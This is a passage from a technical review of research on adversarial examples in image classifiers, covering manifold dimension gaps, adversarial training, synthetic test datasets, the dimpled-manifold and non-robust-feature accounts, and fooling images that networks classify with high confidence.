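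They measured the size of an attack by its *Euclidean length*, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixels, and by its *per-pixel size*, the largest change to any one pixel. By both measures, wider borders made the network easier to fool. As the borders widened, the Euclidean length needed to lower accuracy fell at first and then levelled off. Fashion-MNIST showed the same pattern for per-pixel size, with the same network and 30 epochs of training.

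The second test used ImageNet photographs of dogs and churches at 320, 128 and 64 pixels a side. The classifier was ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image network, trained for 20 epochs, with results averaged over 30 runs. At each resolution it reached a training loss of about 0.02 and an accuracy of 99%, though the paper does not specify whether the accuracy is for training or test images. The table gives the estimated intrinsic dimensions.

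| Pixels a side | Coordinates | Neighbour distances, *k* = 5 | TwoNN | Local principal components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 20.88 | 28.93 | 12 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 21.87 | 30.08 | 12 |
| 320 | 307,200 | 22.75 | 31.27 | 12 |

The number of coordinates grows 25-fold, while the dimension estimates grow by less than 10%. These estimators can greatly underestimate a high dimension, so the estimates may not reflect fine detail that only the larger pictures contain. Haldar and colleagues then attacked the networks by changing each pixel by up to 16 of the 255 steps between black and white. At higher resolutions, smaller changes caused errors.

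### Offsets that work as a bias

The theory behind these experiments starts from data in *k* clusters, each with one label. Each point begins in *d* dimensions as its cluster's centre plus a small deviation. A distance-preserving map places it in a larger, *D*-dimensional space, with a gap of *g* = *D* − *d*. Each cluster then receives its own random offset, whose coordinates have standard deviation τ, and each point receives a little noise. When *D* is much larger than *d*, most of each offset lies in directions off the manifold.

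Haldar and colleagues train a two-layer ReLU network to classify these points and assume that training runs to its limit, so nothing remains of the starting weights. The part of the weights perpendicular to the *d*-dimensional signal space still has zero product with the signal, but its product with the offset is nearly the same for every point in a cluster. It therefore acts as an extra *bias*, a constant added to a neuron's sum. Training keeps this constant because it helps the network recognise the cluster. It does no harm on new data from the same source, which have the same offsets, but an attacker can change the offset.

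With more off-manifold coordinates, a smaller change to each one can reverse their combined effect on the score. Suppose red points have an offset of +0.1 in each of 100 off-manifold coordinates, blue points have −0.1, and the weight on each coordinate is 0.1. The offsets then add +1 or −1 to the score. Turning +1 into −1 takes a change of 0.2 per coordinate, with a Euclidean length of 0.2 × √100 = 2. If offsets of the same length are spread over 10,000 coordinates, with each offset and each weight 0.01 in size, they still add +1 or −1, but a change of 0.02 per coordinate reverses the sign. The Euclidean length of that change is also 2.

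By Theorem 4.1, a new point built in the same way gets the correct label with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−*D*/16), which is practically 1 even for *D* = 784. Theorem 4.2 gives upper bounds on the change needed to make the classifier mislabel the same point. The table leaves out constant factors, and *c* is the share of clusters that belong to the smaller class.

| Direction of the change | Euclidean length | Largest change to any coordinate |
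|---|---|---|
| Off the manifold | *d* ÷ (*c*√(*kg*τ<sup>2</sup>)) | *d*√(2 ln(2*g*)) ÷ (*cg*τ) |
| Along the manifold | √(*d* ÷ (*c*<sup>2</sup>*k*(2 + τ<sup>2</sup>))) | (√*d* + τ√(2 ln(2*d*))) ÷ (*c*(2 + τ<sup>2</sup>)) |

The assumptions limit τ<sup>2</sup> to about *d*/*D*, so an offset's total length is at most about √*d*, however many coordinates share it. With τ<sup>2</sup> at that limit and a very large gap, the Euclidean bound levels off at √*d* ÷ (*c*√*k*) for a change off the manifold and √*d* ÷ (*c*√(2*k*)) for a change along it. The off-manifold change is thus no shorter than the change along the manifold, and its bound is much larger when the offsets are smaller. Only its size per coordinate goes to zero as the gap *g* grows, roughly in proportion to √(ln *g* ÷ *g*). Increasing the gap from 1,000 to 100,000 makes the per-coordinate bound about eight times smaller. The attack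 is hard to see because it is spread thinly over many pixels.

Upper bounds do not give the length of the shortest attack, so Haldar and colleagues also simulated their clusters. They set *d* to 100, varied *D*, and searched for the attack strength that lowered accuracy to 10%. The strengths followed the predicted trends. When the attack could go in any direction, a smaller share of it lay along the manifold as *D* grew. With *D* fixed at 2,000, raising *d* made the network more robust.

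The simulation matters more than usual because the theorem's assumptions are so strict. Their constants, taken literally, require an intrinsic dimension of more than two million even with two clusters, compared with 100 in the simulation and perhaps 30 in photographs. The theorem is best read as describing a mechanism and how it scales.

### Other explanations for the same results

The padded digits do not quite match the theory, because every digit has the same border, and a shared offset cannot help a network tell one cluster from another. Leftover starting weights could also explain the result. A border 10 pixels wide raises the number of inputs to the 100-neuron layer from 1,568 to 4,608. Two positions deep inside the border always contain the same grey, so training updates their weights identically and never changes the initial difference between those weights. An attacker can exploit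 that difference by making one position lighter and the other darker. Repeating the padding experiment with smaller starting weights would help distinguish the two explanations.

The fixed number of epochs is another possible confound, since a network with more inputs may be at a different stage of training after 10 epochs. The version that stopped at a loss of 0.02 addresses part of this problem, and Haldar and colleagues offer both versions as evidence for the same conclusion. The photograph networks also ended at similar losses. But networks with the same loss can still differ in how much progress they have made in directions where the data vary little.

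ResNet18 has the same number of weights at all three resolutions because it averages over positions before its output. But a filter of fixed size covers a 25 times smaller share of a 320-pixel picture than of a 64-pixel one, so the larger pictures may push the network towards finer texture. The choice of attack measure is less of a worry. Copying pixels to enlarge both a 64-pixel picture and a successful attack on it fivefold leaves the attack's per-pixel size unchanged and multiplies its Euclidean length by five. Under a per-pixel limit, a classifier that shrank every picture back to 64 pixels would therefore be equally robust at each resolution, but ResNet18 was not.

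Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) ran the closest recent check, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes and attacked several kinds of network, including some designed to be robust. The distortion needed for a given success rate fell steadily as resolution rose. Forcing the network to give one particular wrong answer took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and the difference narrowed at higher resolutions. The trend is therefore unlikely to be specific to ResNet18 or to images of dogs and churches. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues considered an earlier test by Ali Shafahi and colleagues too simple to settle the matter. That test enlarged small images by copying each pixel into a block.

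Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also examined a rival explanation, *concentration of measure*. In many dimensions, almost every point of a cube lies close to the edge of any region that fills less than half of it. If a class has density at most *U* in a cube with sides of length 1, a random member is either already misclassified or within Euclidean distance ε of an adversarial example with probability at least

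1 − *U* × exp(−πε<sup>2</sup>) ÷ (2πε).

For a class spread evenly over the whole cube, *U* is 1 and the probability at ε = 1 is at least 99.3%. But a class confined to half the range of each of 784 pixels has a density of 2<sup>784</sup>, about 10<sup>236</sup>, and the formula then guarantees nothing. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the volume occupied by real image classes shrinks exponentially as resolution rises, so this argument can't explain the trend they measured. They leave open whether the cause is the data's geometry or the networks' architecture.

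*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* reports that a network's robustness correlates with the dimension of its "perceptual manifold", roughly the set of inputs that the network assigns to a class. On this account, robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension. The ambient and intrinsic dimensions of a given set of images are fixed, yet some networks trained on those images are far more robust than others. The gap between the two dimensions may still play a role, but it cannot alone predict how robust a particular network will be.

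### The tube around the manifold

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give a geometric reason why a classifier can make so many mistakes when the gap is large. If an attacker can move any data point by up to ε, the classifier must be right at every point within ε of the manifold. For a wire in a room, these points form a thin solid tube, which is three-dimensional even though the wire is one-dimensional. In general, the tube has the full dimension of the input space, but all the training points lie along its centre.

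To see how little of the tube the training data cover, draw a ball of radius ε around each training point. For a two-dimensional sheet and *N* points, the balls fill at most this share of the tube's volume:

2πε<sup>2</sup>*N* ÷ (*D* × the area of the sheet).

For manifolds of dimension *k*, the share falls in proportion to 1/*g*<sup>*k*/2</sup> when the gap *g* is large. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell built a data set called PLANES from two parallel square sheets, 20 units a side and 2 units apart, with one class on each. Every point on the sheets was within 1 unit of one of the 450 training points. For ε = 1, the formula gives these limits.

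| Coordinates | Dimension gap | Share of the tube covered, at most | Points needed to cover the tube, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 29% | 1,500 |
| 102 | 100 | 3.5% | 13,000 |
| 502 | 500 | 0.7% | 64,000 |

The same 450 points cover the sheets completely in every row. The tube is harder to cover because most of its volume lies near the surface, as in any high-dimensional ball. A ball of radius 1 centred on the sheet reaches a height of 0.99 only within 0.14 units of its centre, so it misses nearly everything near the tube's surface.

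A classifier can still be right in the uncovered part if it extrapolates well. A *nearest-neighbour classifier*, which copies the label of the closest training example, made no mistakes on PLANES at any gap, because a point moved straight off one sheet towards the other stays closer to the first sheet until halfway. Neural networks did worse. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained them on CIRCLES, two concentric circles of radius 1 and 3 with 1,000 training points on each, and the networks became steadily easier to fool as the gap grew.

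On MNIST, a nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78% accuracy on attacked images that reduced a specially hardened network to 0%. The comparison favours the nearest-neighbour classifier because the attack targeted the network, and an attack designed for nearest neighbours did fool it. Still, the results on PLANES show that errors are avoidable even when the gap is large. Whether they occur depends on how a classifier extrapolates, and the training points do little to correct bad extrapolation.

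### Directions in which the data vary a little

Real images vary slightly even off the manifold, where the tilted boundaries of the previous section matter. In *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed tilted boundaries as an alternative to the idea that adversarial examples arise simply because many tiny changes add up in a linear classifier. They describe classes of images on which linear classifiers don't have this weakness.

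Suppose two classes differ by a large amount in one coordinate and by only 0.01 either way in another. A classifier with the score x<sub>1</sub> + 100x<sub>2</sub> gives the point (1, 0.01) a score of 2. Lowering x<sub>2</sub> by just over 0.02 changes the predicted class, whereas x<sub>1</sub> alone would have to fall by more than 2. The large weight on x<sub>2</sub> may help to fit a few awkward training points. Tanay and Griffin found that weak regularisation lets a classifier overfit by tilting its decision boundary in this way. Very strong regularisation brings the classifier close to picking the class whose average image is nearest, which minimises adversarial examples.

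In their paper on on-manifold inseparability, Haldar and colleagues seem to argue the opposite, that networks are fragile because they have not yet learned enough from the low-variance directions. The two accounts are compatible if we distinguish the variation within a class from the distance between classes. If x<sub>2</sub> is close to +1 for every bird and close to −1 for every insect, it varies little within each class but still gives a safety margin of about 1, so learning to use it makes the classifier more robust. If the values are instead +0.01 and −0.01, relying on x<sub>2</sub> makes the classifier fragile.

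Haldar and colleagues cite earlier work in which reducing images to their principal components did not make networks robust. This is awkward for the dimension-gap explanation, because deleting the unused directions should have solved the problem if they were its only cause. Haldar and colleagues reply that slow learning remains a problem even after those directions are deleted. For linear classifiers, they show that the loss falls quickly only to a level roughly proportional to ν × ln 2, where ν measures how much the classes overlap in the high-variance directions. If the constant of proportionality is about 1, an overlap of 2% puts that level at 0.014. A network could then reach the loss of 0.02 used in the padding experiment before it had learned much from the low-variance directions.

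### Filling the gap by adversarial training

*Adversarial training* puts training examples into the tube. At each step, the engineer searches for the change of at most ε to each training image that most raises the loss, then trains the network on the altered image with the original label. The possible training inputs now fill balls with the full dimension of the input space, so the dimension gap is zero in Haldar and colleagues' account. Their later theory adds that the altered images vary more in the low-variance directions, which speeds up learning in those directions. If the standard deviation in such a direction rose from 1% to 10% of the standard deviation along the manifold, the 10,000-fold slowdown in the previous section would fall to 100-fold.

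*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability (2019)* offers a matching conjecture that adversarial training removes the boundary's tilt along low-variance directions. In its experiments, networks trained against stronger attacks had adversarial examples that lay closer to the image manifold. This would be expected if changes off the manifold had become less effective at fooling the networks, but it does not prove that tilting was the cause.

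The method adds a lot of computation, because searching for the worst change usually takes several extra passes through the network for every training step. The altered images also still surround only the training points. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained networks on PLANES against changes of up to 1 unit, but smaller changes could still fool them, more easily as the gap grew. Raising the number of training points from 450 to 1,682 and then to 6,498 helped, but a nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points remained more robust. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, on sheets of dimension *k*, a method that guarantees correct answers only inside the balls can need at least 2<sup>*k*/2</sup> times as many examples as nearest neighbours, or about a thousand times as many for *k* = 20. This is a worst case, since real networks do extrapolate beyond the balls.

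A robust boundary can also require a larger network. In two dimensions, a ReLU network's decision boundary is made of straight segments. Three segments are enough to separate circles of radius 1 and 3, but keeping the boundary at least 0.9 from both circles requires at least eight, and keeping it at least 0.99 away requires at least 23.

Training against one kind of attack gives limited protection against others. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, for two concentric spheres in many dimensions, the boundary most robust to per-pixel changes passes very close to the inner sphere in Euclidean distance. They cite a well-known network trained against per-pixel changes whose accuracy dropped to 35% under Euclidean attacks and to 0% under attacks that could change only a few pixels but could change them by any amount.

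The engineer must also choose ε, and every altered image keeps its original label however much it has changed. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell show an altered digit that they think most people would read as an 8. The adversarially trained network classified it as a 0 with 91% confidence.

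## Artificial data sets whose manifold is known exactly

Nobody can say for certain whether a slightly altered photograph still lies on the data manifold. Lenses and image compression leave faint patterns in real photographs, so a faint pattern added to the pixels might be one that a real camera could produce. Some researchers therefore generate their data from a formula. The formula determines which inputs are on the manifold and what their correct labels are, so researchers can check where a classifier's mistakes lie and whether its answers off the manifold are systematic.

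### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, trained a classifier to tell which of two concentric spheres a random point lies on. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3 in a 500-dimensional space. The classifier, a ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 10 million new points from each sphere, so its error rate is almost certainly below 0.15 per million.

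They then searched for mistakes on the spheres themselves. They moved a data point slightly in the direction that most increased the loss, rescaled it to its original radius, and repeated this up to 1,000 times. Each rescaled point is a possible data point with the same correct label as the first. The search found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

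These errors lie inside the support, so a test set could contain one, but they are too rare to appear in any test set of realistic size. The leftover weights in the flat-subspace example are different, because no test on data from the same source can reveal them.

A simpler network, which squares its neurons' sums instead of applying ReLU, shows how this is possible. After a rotation of the coordinates, its output is

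score = α<sub>1</sub>z<sub>1</sub><sup>2</sup> + … + α<sub>500</sub>z<sub>500</sub><sup>2</sup> − 1,

and a negative score means the inner sphere. On the inner sphere the squares add up to 1, so the score cannot be positive if every α is at most 1. On the outer sphere they add up to 1.69, so the score cannot be negative if every α is at least 1/1.69, or about 0.59. The classifier is perfect if and only if all 500 numbers lie between 0.59 and 1.

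Suppose that α<sub>1</sub> is 1.2 and the other 499 are 0.8. The inner-sphere point with z<sub>1</sub> = 1 gets a score of +0.2, which is wrong. But an inner-sphere point is misclassified only if its first coordinate accounts for more than half of its squared length, which is true of fewer than one random point in 10<sup>75</sup>. The squared length of a typical point is spread over all 500 coordinates, so its score depends almost entirely on the average α.

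When Gilmer and colleagues trained this network on 50 million points, all 500 numbers ended up in the right range. With one million points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but most of the numbers were out of range (the paper reports 325 in one place and 394 in another). They also trained a network starting from a perfect setting. Its average loss fell further, but after 1,000 steps the search could find errors again. Training reduces the average loss, and such rare points contribute almost nothing to it.

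### How the error rate limits the distance to the nearest error

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that a classifier's errors must lie close to typical points on the sphere unless its error rate is extremely low. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. By a theorem in geometry, those errors are farthest from the rest of the sphere when they form a single round cap, like the Arctic on a globe. On an ordinary globe, a cap with 1% of the area is more than 78 degrees of latitude from the equator.

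In 500 dimensions it comes much closer. Each coordinate of a random point is roughly normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√500, or about 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. To contain 1% of them, the cap must start just 2.33 standard deviations away, at a height of about 0.10. In general, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − error rate) ÷ √*n*,

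where *n* is the number of coordinates and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations.

| Error rate on the inner sphere | Limit on the average distance, 500 coordinates | Limit, 5,000 coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.057 | 0.018 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.17 | 0.053 |
| 1 in a million | 0.21 | 0.067 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.23 | 0.074 |

Increasing the distance from 0.10 to 0.21 thus requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than two in a million. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million weights. In all of them, the errors were about as far from typical points as the bound allows. The networks were fragile because they made a few errors in a space where even a small set of errors lies close to most points, and rearranging the same number of errors would hardly have helped.

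Much of this may not apply to images. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions, only one fewer than the space around it, and the fragility comes from the manifold's high dimension. The search found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions. Most estimates of the dimension of image manifolds are below 50, although they could be much too low.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the bound's relevance to MNIST by constructing a hypothetical set of errors at one end of the direction in which the digits vary most. The set contained 1% of the digits, but the average distance from a digit to the set was 6.59. For a real convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was 1.3. An MNIST classifier could therefore be about five times as robust without being more accurate, so the error rate alone cannot explain why ordinary networks are less robust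 than that.

### Curves that cross themselves

People can't see which sphere a 500-dimensional point is on, so they can't judge whether a classifier's mistake on the spheres is obvious or forgivable. In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) designed a task that people can do. The classifier must decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60-pixel picture crosses itself. In the version called SineNet, 1,200 random numbers set the strength, frequency and phase of 300 waves, which add up to a curve. A program then calculates 100 points on the curve, draws the picture from them, and checks whether the line through them crosses itself. Since the picture depends only on those 100 points, with two coordinates each, the manifold has at most 200 dimensions in a 3,600-dimensional space.

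They trained ResNet-34, a standard image network, on 66 million of these pictures, about 55 times as many as in the ImageNet training set. It got 98.75% of test pictures right, compared with 89.35% for the same network trained on about 33,000 pictures. Most of its mistakes were on hard pictures, where a small change in the underlying numbers would change the correct label. The estimated change needed was below the smallest value they tried for 53% of the misclassified pictures, compared with 6% of pictures in general.

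They then attacked the network in the usual way, by changing the pixels, and limited each change to a Euclidean length of 0.15. Such a change is very hard to see, but it reduced accuracy to 12.86%. They ran two more experiments to find out whether leaving the manifold caused the drop.

In the first, they changed the 1,200 numbers instead of the pixels, redrew the picture, and recalculated the correct label. Every picture made this way is on the manifold. In the second, they trained a new network on pictures with random noise added to every pixel. The noise had an average length of 4.8, far larger than the attack's change to a picture, so altered pictures now lay well inside the region covered by the training data.

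| Training pictures | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 98.75% |
| Clean | Pixels, length 0.15 | 12.86% |
| Clean | Along the manifold, most damaging of nine sizes | 94.8% |
| With noise | Pixels, length 0.15 | 92.84% |

The error rate under attack dropped from 87% to about 5% in the first experiment and 7% in the second. Attacks on the pixels had worked on almost any picture, including curves with a large and obvious loop. The remaining errors were mostly on curves close to the true boundary, where a person might hesitate too.

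Neither experiment is conclusive on its own, but together they make a strong case because their results agree closely and their methods have different weaknesses. The on-manifold attack has to search through the formula that draws the curve, which may make errors harder to find, so its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Noise training may make a network smoother in general. When Kindermans and Staats split the successful attacks on the noise-trained network into two components, most of the effect still came from the off-manifold component.

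The result also gets weaker with more pixels. At 120 by 120 pixels, accuracy rose to 99.59% on clean pictures and 98.62% under on-manifold attack, but ordinary networks became easier to fool by changing pixels. With noise training, accuracy was 88.52% under an attack of the same strength per pixel as before. Kindermans and Staats do not expect the method to scale indefinitely, because the volume around the manifold grows so fast. They note that noise training had been much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

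### Letters, digits and clothes

Some data sets fall between invented curves and photographs, and their manifold is partly known. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) uses the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. A picture of a given letter in a given font can vary in only six ways, so a computer can look for the point on the manifold closest to any altered picture. For pictures altered by a standard attack, that point was almost always the original picture, which means the attack had moved the picture away from the manifold at nearly a right angle.

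They found the same on EMNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters, where they approximated the manifold by the flat space through each image's 50 nearest neighbours. But the right angle is weaker evidence than it seems, because an attack whose direction was unrelated to the manifold would also be at nearly a right angle to it. With six manifold directions among 784, a random change has only about 9% of its length along the manifold.

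They trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network both by changing pixels directly and by moving along the manifold. For EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they had to approximate the manifold with an image generator for each class. The attacks along the manifold changed something a person would notice, such as the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover, and were much harder to find than pixel attacks. As the number of training images grew, the test error and the success rate of attacks along the manifold both fell, but the success rate of ordinary pixel attacks barely changed.

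Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness along the manifold is essentially the same as ordinary accuracy, while robustness to pixel attacks is independent of it. Held-out accuracy is therefore some evidence of robustness along the manifold but almost none of robustness to pixel attacks. Their conclusion also fits the spheres, where Gilmer and colleagues' bound relates the error rate to errors on the manifold. The link between accuracy and robustness along the manifold was weaker for Fashion-MNIST, where the generators were less faithful, and on CelebA, a set of photographs of faces, most of the supposedly on-manifold images looked unrealistic.

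Training against pixel attacks usually lowers accuracy. In these experiments, it could match the accuracy of normal training with 1.5 to 2 times as many images. Robustness therefore seems to require more data, but the experiments show no sign that it fundamentally conflicts with accuracy.

### The dimpled manifold

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, propose an explanation for how the decision boundary gets so close to the data. They picture all real images on a flat horizontal sheet in the middle of a room, with cats and bowls of guacamole scattered across it. In their account, the boundary is another nearly horizontal sheet, rather than a set of vertical walls between the two groups. During the first few epochs of training, it moves until it almost coincides with the sheet of images, which they call *clinging*.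 Then it slowly develops shallow dents that pass just below each cat and just above each guacamole, which they call *dimpling*.

Shallow dents are enough if the network's output changes steeply in the vertical direction. An adversarial example is then a short vertical step through the nearest dent. This also explains why adversarial changes look like faint static rather than like the class the network predicts, such as guacamole. The step is at right angles to the images and is spread thinly over all the pixels.

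The two phases are visible when Shamir and colleagues train small networks on a line in a plane or a sheet in three-dimensional space. They couldn't view the boundary directly in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, so they measured the average distance from test images to the boundary during training. It fell quickly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated. But the distance was small even before training, so the boundary had little room to move toward the images in the clinging phase.

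They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. They used it to split adversarial changes to MNIST and CIFAR-10 images into a component along the manifold and a component off it. The on-manifold component was small and meaningful. In an attack that changed an 8 into a 2, it began to open the loops of the 8. By itself it hardly affected the network's output, whereas the off-manifold component was almost enough to change the answer. Attacks restricted to on-manifold directions from the start needed a much larger change than attacks restricted to off-manifold directions.

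Attacks restricted to the manifold would have to be somewhat longer than unrestricted ones even if the decision boundary had no dimples. If one in every fifty directions lies along the manifold and the classifier's output is equally steep in all directions, a restricted attack must be about √50, or seven, times as long as an unrestricted one. The measured ratio would have to exceed seven to be evidence that the output is especially steep perpendicular to the manifold.

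The model also implies that the network develops these slopes because they make training easier. But Odelia Melamed, one of the model's three proponents, later proved with other colleagues that for data in a flat subspace, what remains of the starting weights after training is enough to produce steep slopes.

A further difficulty is that an adversarial example made for one network often fools another with a different design and different starting weights, even though the random leftovers and the dents should both differ between networks. Shamir and colleagues list this transfer as the main open problem for their model and suggest that the common shape of the image manifold may help explain it.

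### Training on images with seemingly wrong labels

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that adversarial examples transfer between networks because networks trained on similar images learn many of the same *non-robust features*. These are patterns that help to predict the correct label but that a tiny change to the pixels can reverse. People do not notice them, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them. An adversarial change replaces the pattern of one class with that of another.

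Their main experiment is easiest to follow with two classes, birds and bicycles. They first train a network on ordinary photographs. They then alter each bird photograph slightly so that this network classifies it as a bicycle, and they label the altered image "bicycle". They do the same in reverse for the bicycle photographs. To a person, every image in the new training set has the wrong label. They then train a new network on these images alone and test it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

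Ilyas and colleagues report that the second network had good accuracy on the ordinary test images. If the small changes were meaningless, the network could only have learned from what people see in the images, so it would have called birds bicycles and bicycles birds, and scored far below the 50% it could get by guessing. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeats the experiment and confirms the good accuracy, including in the version where the visible content always points to the wrong answer. It also reports on a companion data set built to contain only robust features. A network trained on that set was moderately accurate and moderately robust, even though it was not trained against attacks.

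### Whether the answers are arbitrary

On this account, a classifier's response to a small off-manifold change follows a pattern that is useful on real data, so calling it arbitrary is misleading. The account also makes the term "off-manifold" questionable, because a coordinate that is exactly zero in every real image cannot help to predict anything. Real images must vary at least slightly in any predictive pattern, so non-robust features must lie along the manifold or in directions in which the data vary a little.

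Shamir and colleagues reply with a geometric explanation of the same experiment. Suppose the first network's boundary runs one unit below the cats and one unit above the guacamoles. The attack moves each cat two units down, where it is labeled "guacamole", and each guacamole two units up, where it is labeled "cat". A second network trained on these images needs a boundary above the lowered cats and below the raised guacamoles. If that boundary runs one unit from each of them, it matches the first. Ordinary cats are then above it and ordinary guacamoles below it, so the second network classifies both correctly.

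The reply depends on exactly where the second boundary lies. A flat boundary at height zero would also fit all the altered images, since every image labelled "cat" is above it and every image labelled "guacamole" is below. Real photographs, at height zero, would then lie on the boundary, and the network would classify them no better than chance. The dimpled model therefore requires the second network to make dents of just the right depth.

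In Ilyas and colleagues' account, real cats lie slightly above zero and real guacamoles slightly below, perhaps at +0.1 and −0.1, and the flat boundary classifies them correctly. This seems the simpler explanation, and it matches the low-variance directions in Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries. Geometry is still part of the explanation, because real images support the network's rule at +0.1, but none lie at +2, where the network is extrapolating a real pattern.

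Shamir and colleagues regard the two accounts as complementary. Ilyas and colleagues claim less than their title suggests. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, they accept that adversarial examples can also come from what they call bugs, such as overfitting to a limited number of examples or the geometry of high-dimensional spaces. The spheres are a clear example. The correct rule depends only on distance from the centre, but errors remain because a network can classify almost every point correctly without learning that rule. The forum post *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes gradient descent as too smart in one experiment and too dumb in the other.

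The wrong-label experiment may also leak ordinary information about the classes. A change that makes a network classify a picture of a dog as a plane may tint the picture slightly blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. The second network could learn from this tint, and its good test score would then be little evidence about the rest of the change.

SineNet's designers could be fairly confident that it contained no accidental clues of this kind, because the label depends only on whether the curve crosses itself. Ordinary adversarial examples were still very common. Kindermans and Staats say that their results do not contradict Ilyas and colleagues, since a few errors far from the true boundary remained in both experiments. But most of the errors disappeared once the training data covered the surrounding region, as one would expect if the network's answers there had previously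 had little to do with the task.

Work from 2026 treats both kinds of error as real. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* defines *adversarial bugs* as adversarial examples that do not directly exploit non-robust features, and argues that the theory of Ilyas and colleagues does not cover them. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* objects that if networks were fragile only because they use certain brittle features, a robust network should differ only by ignoring those features, which would not explain why its whole perceptual manifold is narrower.

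To measure perceptual manifolds, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli started from images of random static and changed them until a network assigned at least 90% confidence to a given class. They then calculated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied substantially. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this number was about 3,060 out of 3,072, compared with about 10 for real images of one class. For the most robust of the 18 networks they tested, it was about 250.

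The figures of 3,060 and 250 are better read as measures of how much an image must change before a network classifies it confidently than as dimensions in the strict sense. A network's confidence changes continuously, so any image above 90% is surrounded by a small region of other images above 90%, and that region extends in all 3,072 directions. An ordinary network reaches 90% confidence after a very small change to the static, so the figure of 3,060 mainly reflects variation in the static itself. Robust networks require a much larger change, and for a few classes the result is a recognisable horse, dog or deer. For those classes, at least, the network's outputs far from the data are related to what the class looks like.

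## Noise images and other inputs far from the data: why confidence rises

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) ran a similar search with an evolutionary algorithm in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, more than a decade before Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli turned static into confidently classified images. They had hoped the algorithm would produce recognisable pictures of digits and objects, but it mostly produced static and abstract patterns, many of which the networks classified with more than 99% confidence.

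### Evolved images

For each class, the algorithm keeps the image that has received the highest confidence so far. At each step it picks one of these images at random, changes it slightly and runs it through the network. If the network's confidence in any class is higher than that class's record, the new image replaces the old one. The search uses only the confidence, so whether people would recognise an image does not affect its selection.

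Nguyen and colleagues built the images in two ways. In the first, every pixel starts at a random value and changes independently, and the results look like static. In the second, a small separate network computes the colour of each pixel from its position, which gives symmetric patterns with repeated shapes.

Within 50 generations, the search found static-like images for all ten digits that an MNIST network with a test error of 0.94% classified with at least 99.99% confidence. AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations, its median confidence for static-like images was 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99%. For the regular patterns, its median confidence reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations, about the same as for real photographs.

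Many of the regular patterns contain something typical of their class. The "starfish" has the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" has red stitching on white. Two AlexNet-type networks that differed only in their starting weights gave the same label to 64% of such images, so the images did not depend only on the quirks of one network. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a classifier has to learn only what distinguishes the classes, not what a whole starfish looks like. The region it assigns to a class can then be much larger than the region the real examples occupy, and images deep inside the assigned region can get high confidence without resembling any example.

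Adding fooling images to the training set as a separate class did not solve the problem on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues trained a new network with 6,000 fooling images, evolved new images against it, added 1,000 of those to the training set and repeated the process. After 15 rounds, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still found new ones that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

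On ImageNet, retraining with 9,000 added fooling images reduced the median confidence on newly evolved patterns from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures into the fooling class. People had bred these pictures on a website that uses the same kind of auxiliary network as the fooling images, so the classifier had apparently learned to detect that drawing method. The drop in confidence therefore does not show that the classifier would give low confidence to other kinds of unfamiliar image.

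### Why a ReLU network becomes certain far from the data

Nguyen and colleagues had to search for their images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that multiplying almost any input by a large enough number gives the same confidence in ReLU networks without a search.

The proof starts from the fact that, as long as no neuron switches between active and inactive, each class score is an *affine* function of the input, meaning a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant. A network has finitely many neurons, so it has finitely many patterns of active and inactive neurons. These patterns divide the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and the scores are affine in each region. This also holds for networks with convolutional layers, residual connections (which add a layer's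 input to its output) and the usual kinds of pooling.

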